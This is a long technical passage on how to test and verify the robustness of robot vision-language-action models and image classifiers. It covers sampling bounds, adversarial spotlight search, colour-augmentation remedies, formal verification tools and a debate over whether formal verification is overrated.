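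Suppose the camera angle can range from −10 to 10 degrees, and the robot always fails within a band 0.02 degrees wide but nowhere else. If the angle changes at random before every episode, the robot fails about once in a thousand episodes, which may be acceptable. If someone bolts the camera down at an angle inside the band, the robot fails every time. The 0.6 per cent bound applies to the average failure rate over the range, not to the rate at the worst point. Bounding the worst case requires knowing how quickly the robot's behaviour can change between test points. With that knowledge, testing on a fine enough grid can amount to a proof.

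A change in the distribution has a similar effect. A robot tested under uniformly drawn brightness may be used mostly in the evening, when dim light is common. If no condition is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test, the bound rises from 0.6 to at most 6 per cent. If some condition is 200 times as likely, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and is useless.

### Comparing two conditions

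Most robustness studies compare two success rates to test whether new lighting makes the robot perform worse. Small samples make this comparison unreliable. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a tester needs about 100 real trials to estimate a single success rate to within ten points either way. The paper also cites an example in which two policies ran 20 trials each and their success rates differed by 18 points. There was still a better than one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy was the better one.

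Matched trials allow the same comparison with fewer trials than two separate groups would need. The tester runs the same task from the same starting positions under both lights and looks at the pairs in which only one run succeeded. By the same paper's estimate, 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference between policies. A simulator can restore the exact starting scene, but on a real table somebody has to put every object back by hand.

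Testers often want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear, but checking an ordinary 95 per cent interval after every trial and stopping on that basis raises the error rate above 5 per cent. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a test that remains valid whenever the tester stops. The test needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than standard methods with a fixed sample size, and it distinguished between policies faster when it used scores for partial progress as well as final success.

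### Guarantees for an unmodified network

Sampling can also bound how much a network's outputs change, without replacing the network with a smoothed version. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) do this for YOLO, a widely used object detector, in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*. They estimate that even basic bound propagation might require more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a network of this size.

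Their method first runs the detector on a set of randomly altered images and records the largest change in each output number. It then draws N new images and finds the smallest factor c for which every output stays within c times its recorded change. With confidence 1 − β, a further random image will keep all its outputs within these limits with probability at least 1 − α, provided that

N ≥ 2·ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2·ln(2/α)/α

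For α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, N is 2,444, regardless of how many outputs the network has. For every output within the limits, a solver then checks YOLO's final step, which discards overlapping boxes around objects. If a correct box always remains, the detector will find the object in at least 99 per cent of the random images.

The formula requires more samples than necessary. The factor c is the largest of N numbers, so the argument for failure-free trials applies directly, and 688 samples give the same guarantee.

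The sampling step would also work for a VLA. A tester could draw 688 random brightness levels for one scene and record the largest change in any number in the action chunk. One guarantee would cover the whole chunk, whereas median smoothing needs a separate bound for each number. OpenVLA could run the 688 queries in less than two minutes. The result would apply to only one query in one scene, not a whole episode.

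How much the remaining 1 per cent matters depends on the perturbation. Liu, Chi and colleagues study small changes to individual pixels. Random pixel noise almost never produces the pattern that harms a network most, so every dangerous image could easily fall within the excluded 1 per cent. Brightness has only one parameter, so the excluded part is a small share of a range that a tester can examine more closely.

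### Sampling rare failures more often

If failures are rare, most ordinary trials succeed and add little information. Importance sampling oversamples conditions suspected of causing failures. To correct for this, it weights each result by the condition's probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the test distribution.

If a robot fails only in the darkest 0.1 per cent of a brightness range, 500 uniform draws will produce 0.5 failures on average. If the tester instead draws half of the trials from the darkest 1 per cent and half from the whole range, conditions in that darkest 1 per cent become 50.5 times as likely, and the expected number of failures rises to about 25. The tester corrects for this by giving each failure a weight of 1/50.5. The weighted estimate is still 0.1 per cent on average, but its standard error falls from 0.14 to 0.02 percentage points.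 Uniform sampling would need about 27,000 trials for the same precision.

Without the weights, the robot would wrongly appear to fail in 5 per cent of conditions. Filtering in LIBERO-Plus and the choice of harmful combinations in VLA-GAUGE also shift the test towards certain conditions, but neither benchmark weights its success rates to correct for this. An optimiser that searches for harmful conditions, like the one that Watanabe and colleagues compare with random spotlights, also lacks such weights and can't by itself estimate how common failures are.

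Importance sampling depends on a good guess about where the failures are. If the failing band is at the bright end instead, only half of the 500 trials could fall in it, and the probability of missing it rises from 61 to 78 per cent. If the tester drew every trial from the darkest 1 per cent, the estimated failure rate would be zero, however many trials they ran.

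## Searching for the worst lighting and object positions

Worst-case search uses an optimiser to guide sampling towards the conditions that most harm the model's performance. It suits a tester who only wants to know whether a harmful condition exists, not how common it is. It can find failures that random testing would probably miss, but the success rate across its trials doesn't estimate performance in ordinary use.

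### The search loop

The tester chooses a range for each parameter, such as the height and brightness of a lamp, and a score that measures how much a setting hurts the VLA's performance. A program picks a setting, runs some episodes and calculates the score. It then uses all the scores so far to pick the next setting, and repeats this until the budget runs out. The program needs only the settings and the scores, so it works on any VLA without access to the network's weights.

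The score should rise gradually as the robot gets closer to failing. Suppose the gripper has 1 centimetre to spare on each side of a mug and moves further left as the light dims. When it is 8 millimetres off, the robot still succeeds, so a score that counts only failures stays at zero. A score that also measures the gripper's displacement has already risen, which leads the program to try dimmer light.

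Optimisers differ in how they pick the next setting. CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, draws a batch of settings from a normal distribution over the parameters, ranks them by damage, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the most harmful ones. It also widens the distribution in directions where harmful settings lie and narrows it in others. If the first batch centres on normal lamp brightness and the most harmful settings are at 60 to 80 per cent of that level, the next batch will centre on a dimmer one.

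The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) divides past trials into a harmful group and the rest, then selects settings that are common in the harmful group and rare in the other. Suppose that the dimmest tenth of the range contained 6 of the 10 most harmful lamps (60 per cent) but only 2 of the other 40 (5 per cent). The share is 12 times as high in the harmful group, so TPE will probably try another lamp nearby.

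### One spotlight for every episode

Watanabe and colleagues use TPE in FLARE, their search over the six spotlight parameters. They chose it because a more common method, based on Gaussian processes, becomes slow after hundreds of trials. FLARE runs 300 trials, the first 50 with random parameters. Each trial covers five of the ten tasks in a LIBERO group, alternating between the two halves. On one graphics card, the search took 4 to 8 hours for the Spatial tasks and 13 to 14 for the Long tasks.

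The score for one episode is

L = average distance + 2 × final distance + 5 × F

where the distances are between the gripper's positions with and without the spotlight, and F is 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds. With distances in metres, an average of 0.2 and a final distance of 0.4 give a score of 1 for a success and 6 for a failure. Failures therefore dominate until nearly every episode fails, and after that only the distances separate one lamp from another. Watanabe and colleagues also removed each of the three terms in turn. Every version of the score still found a lamp that reduced success to zero, and the trajectory errors fell only slightly.

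They trained SmolVLA on LIBERO for 200,000 steps and tested it for 500 episodes in each group. Every episode in the random condition had a new spotlight, while all 500 in the optimised condition had the same spotlight. The table gives success rates in per cent, including those of a second SmolVLA trained with broad colour changes.

| Tasks | Training images | Normal light | Random spotlights | Optimised spotlight |
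|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Unaltered | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Spatial | Broad colour changes | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Object | Unaltered | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Object | Broad colour changes | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| Long | Unaltered | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| Long | Broad colour changes | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 |

Under the spotlight, the ordinary model also moved the gripper far from its usual path. In the worst Long episode, the gripper was 115.5 centimetres from where it had been at the same step in normal light. This measure covers only episodes that succeeded in normal light and failed under the spotlight, and an arm that follows the right path too late also counts as displaced.

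OpenVLA did almost as badly. The optimised spotlight reduced its success rate from 84.0 to 1.6 per cent on the Spatial tasks, from 64.8 to 11.2 per cent on the Object tasks and from 54.8 to 10.4 per cent on the Long tasks. If the spotlight came from a search on SmolVLA, a new search on OpenVLA might find one that reduces its success rate further.

Random spotlights alone cut SmolVLA's success on the Spatial tasks by 66 points, so most of its loss doesn't depend on the optimiser. The table doesn't show how much the optimiser contributed to the rest, because it compares one selected spotlight with the average of many random ones. The worst of 300 random spotlights might also have made every episode fail. Measuring the optimiser's contribution would require giving random search the same 300 trials and comparing the worst spotlight each method finds.

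These lamps are much harsher than the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus, under which ten other models still averaged 61 per cent. The spotlight could be any colour, and the lighting never varied in training. Shadows were rendered in every test but not in training. The model therefore scored its 81.2 per cent in normal light with ordinary shadows present, but a spotlight casts new ones, and Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test shadows separately. Shadows alone probably don't explain the collapse, because the second model also trained without them and kept nearly all of its success under the same kinds of spotlight.

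### A model that no longer needs colour

Randomly altering the training images looks like an easy solution. For the second model, Watanabe and colleagues randomly changed the hue of each image by up to 180 degrees in either direction, multiplied saturation by 0 to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and made smaller changes to contrast and sharpness. The optimised spotlight then had almost no effect on the model.

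They suspected that the model with broad colour training had stopped using colour, so they tested both models on greyscale images. The ordinary model's success rate fell from 81.2 per cent to zero on the Spatial tasks, from 89.4 to 10.0 per cent on the Object tasks and from 58.4 per cent to zero on the Long tasks. The model with broad colour training scored 80.1, 90.5 and 47.8 per cent, practically the same as in colour.

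This happens because some of the hue changes shift colours by about 120 degrees on the colour circle, which turns a red ball blue. The instruction still refers to a red ball, and the recorded movement still goes to the ball that was originally red. After enough such examples, colour words no longer help the model predict the movement. LIBERO doesn't detect this problem because its tasks rarely require a robot to tell apart objects that differ only in colour.

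A physical test by Watanabe and colleagues did reveal it. They trained models for a small robot arm with two cameras and a programmable lamp. In one task, the arm had to put a red ball in a black bin, which it can do without seeing colour. In the other, it was told to pick either the red or the blue ball from two that differed only in colour. They used FLARE to generate candidate red, green and blue spotlights in simulation, then chose the one that reduced performance most on the real arm. The table gives success rates in per cent.

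| Model | Training images | One ball, normal | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, normal | Two balls, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Unaltered | 67.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| SmolVLA | Broad colour changes | 77.5 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| SmolVLA | ChromaGuard | 85.0 | 67.5 | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| π0.5 | Unaltered | 77.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 | 18.8 |
| π0.5 | Broad colour changes | 77.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 | 47.5 |
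| π0.5 | ChromaGuard | 80.0 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 55.0 |

SmolVLA with broad colour training succeeded in 48.8 per cent of its 80 trials, about what guessing would produce. It took the right ball 39 times and the wrong-coloured one 37 times, which made up 90.2 per cent of its failures. It failed in some other way 4 times. The ordinary SmolVLA took the right ball 63 times and the wrong one only twice.

### Keeping the hue fixed

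ChromaGuard, the remedy that Watanabe and colleagues propose, makes the same changes to saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but leaves the hue alone, so a red ball may become pale or dark in training but never blue. With this training, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0 per cent of two-ball trials in normal light and never took the wrong ball. Under the spotlight, it succeeded in 88.8 per cent and took the wrong ball twice. In an earlier version of the paper, with half as many trials, the success rates were 97.5 and 92.5 per cent.

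The method helped π0.5 much less. In normal light, the ChromaGuard version took the right ball 41 times and the wrong one 39 times. But the ordinary π0.5 was already near chance, with 38 right and 35 wrong, so the new training had no ability to tell the balls apart to preserve. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the model's pre-training is the cause, but they did not test this. ChromaGuard did help π0.5 grasp under the spotlight, raising its success rate on the one-ball task from 25.0 to 77.5 per cent.

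Red and pink balls are a harder test because they differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which ChromaGuard changes during training. SmolVLA with ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5 per cent of 40 trials in normal light and 72.5 per cent under the spotlight. The ordinary model succeeded in 65.0 per cent in normal light and 20.0 per cent under the spotlight. Whenever the ChromaGuard model failed under the spotlight, it chose the ball of the wrong colour, so this light made the two colours harder to distinguish.

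Further tests by Watanabe and colleagues on red and blue balls suggest that large brightness changes matter most. With hue already unaltered in training, leaving brightness unaltered too reduced success under the spotlight from 88.8 to 60.0 per cent. Making much smaller changes to brightness and saturation reduced it to 45.0 per cent. Leaving saturation unaltered made no measurable difference (87.5 per cent). None of these versions took a wrong-coloured ball in normal light, which supports the idea that the hue changes had caused the confusion.

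In the published formula for ChromaGuard, training searches for the colour change that causes the largest error on each image, then trains the model on that change. This search would need extra runs of the network, but Watanabe and colleagues report that ChromaGuard uses about as much computing as ordinary image changes, so the program probably draws the colour changes at random. The scores also apply only to one chosen lamp, and a new search aimed at the ChromaGuard model could find a spotlight that harms it more.

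### Object positions

Search works the same way when the parameters describe objects instead of lamps. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, An, He and colleagues (2026) moved one irrelevant object around the table while keeping the target, instruction, camera and robot's starting position the same. With the extra object present, the five VLAs they tested, including π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, failed in 15 to 58 per cent of episodes, and the failures clustered in particular areas.

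To map these areas, they divide the table into a grid and run the same number of episodes with the object in each cell. They then rank the cells by how strongly the results indicate a higher failure rate than in the rest of the table. They checked the reported cells against a map from exhaustive testing using the F1 score, which combines the share of reported cells that are correct with the share of bad cells that the method finds. The grid scored 0.678 on average, compared with 0.410 for random search and 0.500 for an adaptive method. The adaptive method probably does worse here because it concentrates its trials around failures it has already found and runs few elsewhere.

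The grid method always reports the same number of cells, even if the object's position has no effect. Suppose a model fails 20 per cent of the time everywhere, and a tester runs five episodes in each of 100 cells. About six cells will have three or more failures by chance and rank highest. A tester should therefore repeat the episodes in the reported cells before calling them blind spots.

An and colleagues also used the maps to improve the models. They recorded human demonstrations with the object in the reported cells and trained each model on these demonstrations, which cut the overall failure rate by 40 to 85 per cent.

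In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) look for failures that are different from one another, because fifty near-copies of one failure tell a developer little more than the first. They vary which object the robot has to pick up, where it lies and how it is turned. After each episode, they retrain a small model that predicts the probability of failure, p, from the scene. One version of their method then gives every candidate scene a score of

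α·p + (1 − α)·d

where d, from 0 to 1, measures how different the scene is from all earlier ones. The weight α starts near zero and grows to 0.85, so the search explores at first and concentrates on likely failures later.

Suppose one candidate has p = 0.9 and d = 0.1, and another has p = 0.4 and d = 0.8. Halfway through the search, when α is 0.5, their scores are 0.50 and 0.60, so the program runs the second candidate, the unfamiliar scene. Near the end, when α is 0.85, their scores are 0.78 and 0.46, so it runs the first, the likely failure.

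Kanwal and colleagues tested four VLAs on a simple pick-up task. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time in a baseline test and 34.7 per cent in the guided test. The model was the same in both, and the guided test contained more scenes that it fails on, though Kanwal and colleagues describe the difference as a drop in the success rate.

### Does guidance beat random testing?

The most detailed comparison with random search comes from still images, without any robot actions. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) uses its tool, MetaVLM, to test CLIP and BLIP, another open VLM, on 30 underwater photographs. Metamorphic testing changes an image in a way that should leave the model's answer the same and counts any difference as a violation, so it doesn't need correct labels.

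MetaVLM can rotate an image by up to 5 degrees, zoom, shear, shift it sideways, reduce its resolution and increase its contrast, alone or in any combination. Its optimiser, NSGA-II, searches for combinations that change the image as little as possible and the output as much as possible. It keeps a population of combinations, favours those that no other combination beats on both measures, and mixes and alters them to produce the next generation.

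Yousaf and colleagues ran guided and random search ten times on each photograph and compared how well they achieved the two goals together. For CLIP, guided search was significantly better on 16 photographs and random search on one, with no significant difference on 13. For BLIP, the numbers were 11, 7 and 12. This is clear evidence that guided search works better on CLIP but weak evidence that it does on BLIP, since two equally good methods would split 18 wins at least as unevenly as 11 to 7 about half the time.

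The advantage is greatest when the image changes little. The table gives the percentage of altered images that caused a violation. For CLIP, a violation means the confidence score of at least one class changed by 1 percentage point or more. For BLIP, it means the number of objects in some class changed.

| Transformations combined | CLIP, guided | CLIP, random | BLIP, guided | BLIP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
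| 1 | 73.3 | 42.9 | 92.8 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 63.7 | 88.1 | 47.4 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |
| 6 | 99.3 | 91.7 | 76.7 | 58.8 |

When all six transformations are combined, random search finds violations in CLIP almost as often as guided search, because nearly any combination changes the output a little.

Many of these violations may be harmless. A 1-point change in confidence rarely changes a label, and neither method found any violations with a threshold of 5 points and a single transformation. Zooming alone caused 38.1 per cent of the violations that guided search found in BLIP. If zooming in crops the picture, a factor of 1.3 removes about 41 per cent of its area, so a lower object count may be correct. An optimiser selects inputs that raise the score, whether the cause is a flaw in the model or in the test.

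### What a search can prove

A single failure refutes a region claim however the tester found it, as long as the condition lies inside the range and the failure is real. The optimised spotlight reduced SmolVLA's success rate on Spatial tasks to zero, so it also refutes much weaker claims, such as "SmolVLA completes at least half of its Spatial tasks under every spotlight in this range". Another spotlight might still push the arm further off its path.

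A tester who wants to make claims about a success rate has to rerun the worst condition, because picking the worst of many noisy scores exaggerates the drop in success. Suppose a robot succeeds 80 per cent of the time in every light, and a search runs 300 trials of five episodes each. On average, two of the trials will have at most one success, and the search will report one of them as the worst light even though the light has no effect. Watanabe and colleagues avoid this error by testing the chosen spotlight again in 500 separate episodes.

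A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that the untested settings are safe. If the score is flat everywhere outside a narrow failing band, it can't guide the optimiser, which is then as likely to miss the band as random sampling is. The optimiser can also use most of its trials near a moderately harmful setting while a much worse one lies elsewhere.

A search that finds no failures gives a weaker bound on the failure rate than a random test of the same size. For 300 random trials without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1 per cent. In a search like FLARE, only the 50 random trials at the start would support such a bound, and it would be 5.8 per cent. The other 250 depend on earlier results and cluster in the regions the optimiser searched.

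On the Spatial tasks, the optimised spotlight did no more harm than random ones to the SmolVLA with broad colour training. This reassuring result was misleading, because the model had stopped using colour. Trying other lights would not have revealed this, since the search varied only the light and the tasks hardly ever required colour.

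## Proof and sampling compared on the same question

Suppose a tester wants to know how much a photograph can be brightened before a network changes its label. A search finds a wrong label at a shift of 0.30, and a verifier proves that the label holds for every shift up to 0.22. The safe range therefore ends somewhere between 0.22 and 0.30. More computing can narrow this gap, because finer splitting may extend the proof and a longer search may find a failure at a smaller shift.

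The search should never find a failure inside the proved range. If it finds one at 0.15, which is inside that range, then the verifier has a bug, rounding has invalidated the proof, or the two programs brighten the image differently. Running both methods is therefore an easy way to check the proof, and a useful one given the coding errors that Durand and colleagues had to correct.

### How narrow the gap can get

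In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) measured both limits for changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. For each image, they used a grid search to find the nearest counterexample, then used their verifier, VeeP, to prove robustness over as much of the range below it as possible. The table gives some of their averages over 50 images, with the proved part as a percentage of the distance to the counterexample. Hue has its own scale.

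| Images and change | Nearest counterexample | VeeP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness and contrast | 0.13 | 94% in 55 min | 59% in 86 min |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 0.42 | 100% in 8 min | 100% in 32 min |
| CIFAR-10, hue | 3.36 | 99% in 28 min | 62% in 59 min |
| ImageNet, brightness | 0.22 | 95% in 69 min | 59% in 88 min |
| ImageNet, hue | 0.99 | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min |

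Across all 14 combinations of network and change, VeeP proved an average of 96 per cent of the distance in 29 minutes. Branch and bound proved 74 per cent in 54 minutes, and splitting the range into equal pieces proved 73 per cent in 62 minutes. For ImageNet brightness, VeeP left a gap of about 0.01, or three brightness levels in an 8-bit image. The grid search may have missed closer counterexamples, in which case VeeP came nearer to the true limit than these figures show.

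VeeP is faster than branch and bound because it predicts how wide a piece the underlying verifier can handle. In one ImageNet example, it started with pieces 0.0001 and 0.001 wide, for which the verifier's lower bounds on the margin were 1.50 and 1.38. From these results it predicted that a piece 0.0028 wide could just be verified, and the bound for that piece was 0.01. All three pieces took about the same time to check, so using wide pieces saves a lot of time. At a typical width of 0.0025, VeeP needs about 80 pieces to cover a range of 0.2. If no piece wider than 0.0028 can be verified, branch and bound must halve the range seven times, with 127 failed attempts and 128 successful ones.

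VeeP stops when its verifier fails to verify a piece only 0.00001 wide. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen assume that this piece contains a counterexample, but the verifier is incomplete and can fail on a safe piece, so the gaps in the table remain undecided.

The ImageNet pictures are 224 by 224 pixels, the same size as OpenVLA's input. On the largest ImageNet network, with 600,000 neurons, VeeP proved 92 per cent of the brightness range in 130 minutes on eight graphics cards. Branch and bound proved 6 per cent in the full three hours allowed. Image size alone therefore does not prevent such proofs for a VLA. However, the developers had trained these networks to resist attacks, which probably made them easier to verify, and the networks contain no attention layers.

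### Trying every possible image

A test of individual images becomes a proof if it includes every image that the change can produce. This is possible for some changes because pixel values in an ordinary digital image are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Brightening by 10.2 gives the same image as brightening by 10 once the values are rounded, so all brightness shifts together produce at most 511 different images.

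*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool built on this idea. It calculates the parameter values at which the image changes and runs the network once for each distinct image. For rotation, VeriVis moves each pixel to the nearest whole position and collects the angles at which any pixel's position changes. For example, a pixel one step to the right of the centre keeps its position until the angle reaches 30 degrees, when it is half a step above the centre line and moves to the next row.

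The table gives the largest number of distinct images for a 224-by-224 picture and the time OpenVLA would need to process them at six queries per second.

| Change | Distinct images | Time for OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 100 steps either way | 200 | 33 seconds |
| Contrast, from half to double | 32,512 | 1.5 hours |
| Rotation, up to 2° either way | 95,496 | 4.4 hours |
| Brightness and contrast together | 6.5 million | 12.5 days |

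The introduction to Pei and colleagues' paper gives the rotation count for 299-by-299 images, but their own results list 225,552 for that size.

If every output were acceptable, this would prove an action property for a complete VLA, though only for one picture, instruction and robot state. The tester wouldn't need the network's weights, and Pei and colleagues ran VeriVis on commercial image services, including Google's and Amazon's. The method also tests the network with its actual rounding, which avoids the problem Szász and colleagues found in proofs about idealised networks. Repeated runs must give the same output, so a tester would need to fix π0's random start.

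The result applies only to changes in the finished digital picture. When a real lamp dims, the light changes before the camera rounds its measurements, and each pixel's value reaches the next whole number at a different moment, so the dimming can produce millions of distinct pictures. Rotation that blends neighbouring pixels has a similar effect.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 vision systems. Averaged over ten pictures per system, the six ImageNet classifiers changed the label for 22 to 43 of the 200 brightness shifts, and four networks that steer a car exceeded the permitted change in steering angle for 36 to 90 of them. The paper also reports that VeriVis proved safety for 31.7 per cent of images, but this figure matches the average for one classifier under four other changes (median smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection), so it shouldn't be taken as a result about brightness or rotation.

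In the one plotted brightness example, the failing shifts followed no obvious pattern. The bracket at the start of this section covers only shifts up to the first failure. Beyond it, safe and unsafe values may alternate, so a coarse grid could easily miss some unsafe values.

VeriVis also found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as a gradient-based search. The extra violations help a developer who wants to retrain on them, but they matter much less to a tester who wants to refute a region claim, since one violation is enough.

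### How many points a grid needs

A grid can also prove a claim about a continuous range if the tester knows how fast the margin can change. Suppose one lighting parameter runs from 0 to 1, the margin is at least 0.25 at every tested point, and its Lipschitz constant is 50. Within 0.005 of a tested point, the margin can fall by at most 50 × 0.005 = 0.25, so it can't become negative. About 100 points spaced 0.01 apart cover the whole range, and OpenVLA could run them in 17 seconds.

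With margin m, Lipschitz constant L and d parameters, the number of points is about

N = (L / 2m)^d

if L limits the change in the margin when all the parameters move at once. For the six spotlight parameters of Watanabe and colleagues, the same values of m and L give 100⁶, or 10¹², points. OpenVLA would need about 5,300 years.

Finding a valid L is difficult even for one parameter. The steepest slope among the tested points may be too low, because the margin may change faster somewhere between them. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but usually a huge one. With the crude figure of 430,000 calculated earlier for 32 layers, testing a single parameter would require 860,000 points and 40 hours of queries.

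VeeP doesn't use one slope for the whole range, because the underlying verifier calculates new limits for each piece. But the number of pieces also multiplies with each added parameter, and VeeP supports only one or two kinds of change at a time. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, verifying brightness changes alone took 8 minutes on one graphics card. Verifying brightness and contrast together took 73 minutes on eight cards, about 75 times as much computing, and VeeP proved slightly less of the range.

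The 3/n bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters, so a tester with six parameters can realistically put an upper bound on the average failure rate by sampling, but can't expect to rule out every failure with a grid.

### False certificates and very small ranges

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, the 2023 workshop paper that objects to false certificates, presents a deterministic method. The method projects a dense 3D point cloud of the scene into the image at enough camera positions to account for every value the pixels can take. It then uses linear programming to find linear upper and lower bounds on those values, which an ordinary verifier can propagate through the network. The paper claims the method needs less computation than randomized smoothing, but only for small camera movements.

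According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition benchmark from the same indoor dataset still used its tiny ranges in 2026. It also simplifies the problem by giving each pixel its own minimum and maximum, which discards the pixels' shared dependence on one camera position. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) likewise describes existing pixel limits for camera movement as covering "only a very limited range". It represents changes in brightness and weather as blends of example images and leaves camera movement to future research.

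The camera-noise certificates described earlier cover movements about 10,000 times as large. Each view is certified with 99 per cent confidence, so a test of 120 views would produce on average at most about one false certificate.

Deterministic proofs can also be wrong, which weakens the objection to false certificates. The program may contain an error, the network may round differently from the verifier's model, or the point cloud may be inaccurate. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often these errors occur. Smoothing also depends on accurate scene data and correct code, but its additional statistical error is known and easy to reduce. For a camera that someone might knock by a few centimetres, the statistical certificate is much more useful than a proof that covers movements of a hundredth of a millimetre.

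### Noise and brightness on the runway

Proof and sampling can also lead to different conclusions about which disturbance is the greater threat. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype Airbus network that sorts 32-by-32-pixel greyscale pictures into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and labels 85.3 per cent of test pictures correctly. For each of the 1,145 correctly labelled pictures, they used the verifier Marabou to look for proofs of robustness at several levels of noise, brightness and contrast. They conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast.

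This result follows partly from the definitions. In Elboher and colleagues' tests, noise of size 0.1 lets every pixel change independently by up to 0.1, which includes every uniform brightness shift of up to 0.1. A network that is robust to the noise on a given picture is therefore also robust to the brightness change, so noise can't be the smaller threat at the same size. The noise queries are also harder to solve because they have 1,024 uncertain pixels, whereas a brightness query has one uncertain number. Elboher and colleagues report the share of queries with a proof, so a query that reaches the time limit of just over six hours lowers the score even if the network is robust.

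They mention heat in the camera sensor as one source of noise. But a verifier has to account for the worst pattern of pixel changes, which random sensor noise would almost never produce. Adding realistic sensor noise to the same pictures might do less harm than changing their brightness. That result wouldn't contradict the proofs, because the test would measure how often a disturbance causes an error, while the proofs address whether it ever can.

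The study also uses an advantage that region claims have over point claims. A proof for all brightness shifts up to 0.3 also covers all shifts up to 0.2, and a counterexample below 0.2 also refutes the claim for 0.3. Elboher and colleagues avoided about 60 per cent of their queries by reusing results in this way. For changes in image contrast, they used a binary search, which starts near the middle of the list of levels and discards the half that the answer settles.

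### One image or many scenes

Each proof so far in this section establishes local robustness, which means robustness for a single image. Pei and colleagues call a model globally safe if it is locally safe for every input, but this is usually too strict a requirement for a classifier. The label has to change somewhere between a mug and a bowl, and two nearly identical images on either side of that boundary will have different labels.

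Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, therefore consider only confident predictions. Their stricter definition requires that a prediction above the confidence threshold not change when the input moves by up to ε. Their more lenient definition forbids a change only if both predictions are above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent, and a model classifies one input as a "mug" with 95 per cent confidence and a nearby one as a "bowl" with 55 per cent. This pair violates the strict definition but not the lenient one. The lenient definition suits a system that sends uncertain cases to a person.

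The verifier must compare two runs of the network for every possible pair of nearby inputs. Bounding each output separately and then subtracting the bounds gives loose results, so Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, also bounds the difference between the runs at every layer. It handled a network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs from wearable sensors, whereas an earlier tool had been tested only up to 15 ReLUs. For changes of up to 0.001, TwoSafe proved the strict property at a threshold of 60 per cent in 1.4 seconds. For changes of up to 0.01, it succeeded only at 99 per cent and ran out of time or memory at the lower thresholds.

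Even 500 ReLUs is far fewer than the 600,000 neurons in VeeP's largest network, and none of TwoSafe's test networks processes images. A global proof also covers many inputs that would never occur. For a camera, almost all the images in a box of all possible pixel values would be random static, not the kitchens and tables that the robot's owner cares about. A tester can draw examples of realistic kitchen pictures, even though no formula describes the set of all of them.

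A tester can therefore combine sampling and proof. For example, a tester could draw 500 random pictures from the robot's camera, each with its instruction and robot state, and try all 200 brightness shifts on each. This takes 100,000 queries, or about 4.6 hours for OpenVLA. If every action stays within tolerance, the 3/n bound, with n = 500 pictures, gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.6 per cent of pictures from the same source have any failing shift.

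The tester could instead draw 100,000 pictures and try one random shift on each. If there are no failures, the average failure rate is at most 0.003 per cent. A picture with at least one failing shift fails on at least 1 in 200 draws, so the share of such pictures is at most 200 × 0.003 = 0.6 per cent. This is the same limit as before, but the limit on the average failure rate is 200 times lower than the first test can establish. If new pictures are easy to obtain, it is better to spread the queries over more of them.

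This works only because the list of shifts is finite. In a continuous range, a failing band can be so narrow that random draws almost never hit it. Then no number of successful draws can put an upper bound on the share of pictures that have such a band. Proofs over the whole range for 500 random pictures would still bound that share at 0.6 per cent.

### The case against formal verification

Some researchers think advocates of formal verification promise far too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a network with even a few billion parameters is much too large for current verifiers. He also argues that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant to the network that actually runs. His broadest objection is that someone still has to show that the model of the world used in a proof is accurate. He would rather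 spend that effort on identifying threats directly.

Hatfield-Dodds has long maintained a popular tool that tests software with random inputs, but he also supports verification as one of several methods. He mainly criticises ambitious proposals, such as one by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require proof that the products of DNA-making machines are safe for humans. He considers this far beyond present knowledge of biology. Other sceptics argue more generally that any proof about a physical system covers only an approximation, because nobody has complete formal rules for the system or complete measurements of its starting state.

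Proofs about images usually claim much less than this. The statement "the label stays the same for every brightness shift up to 0.2" requires no model of a kitchen or a human body. It models the shift only as adding the same number to every pixel, and anyone can check whether the verifier represents that correctly. The statement can be true even if no lamp changes an image in exactly this way.

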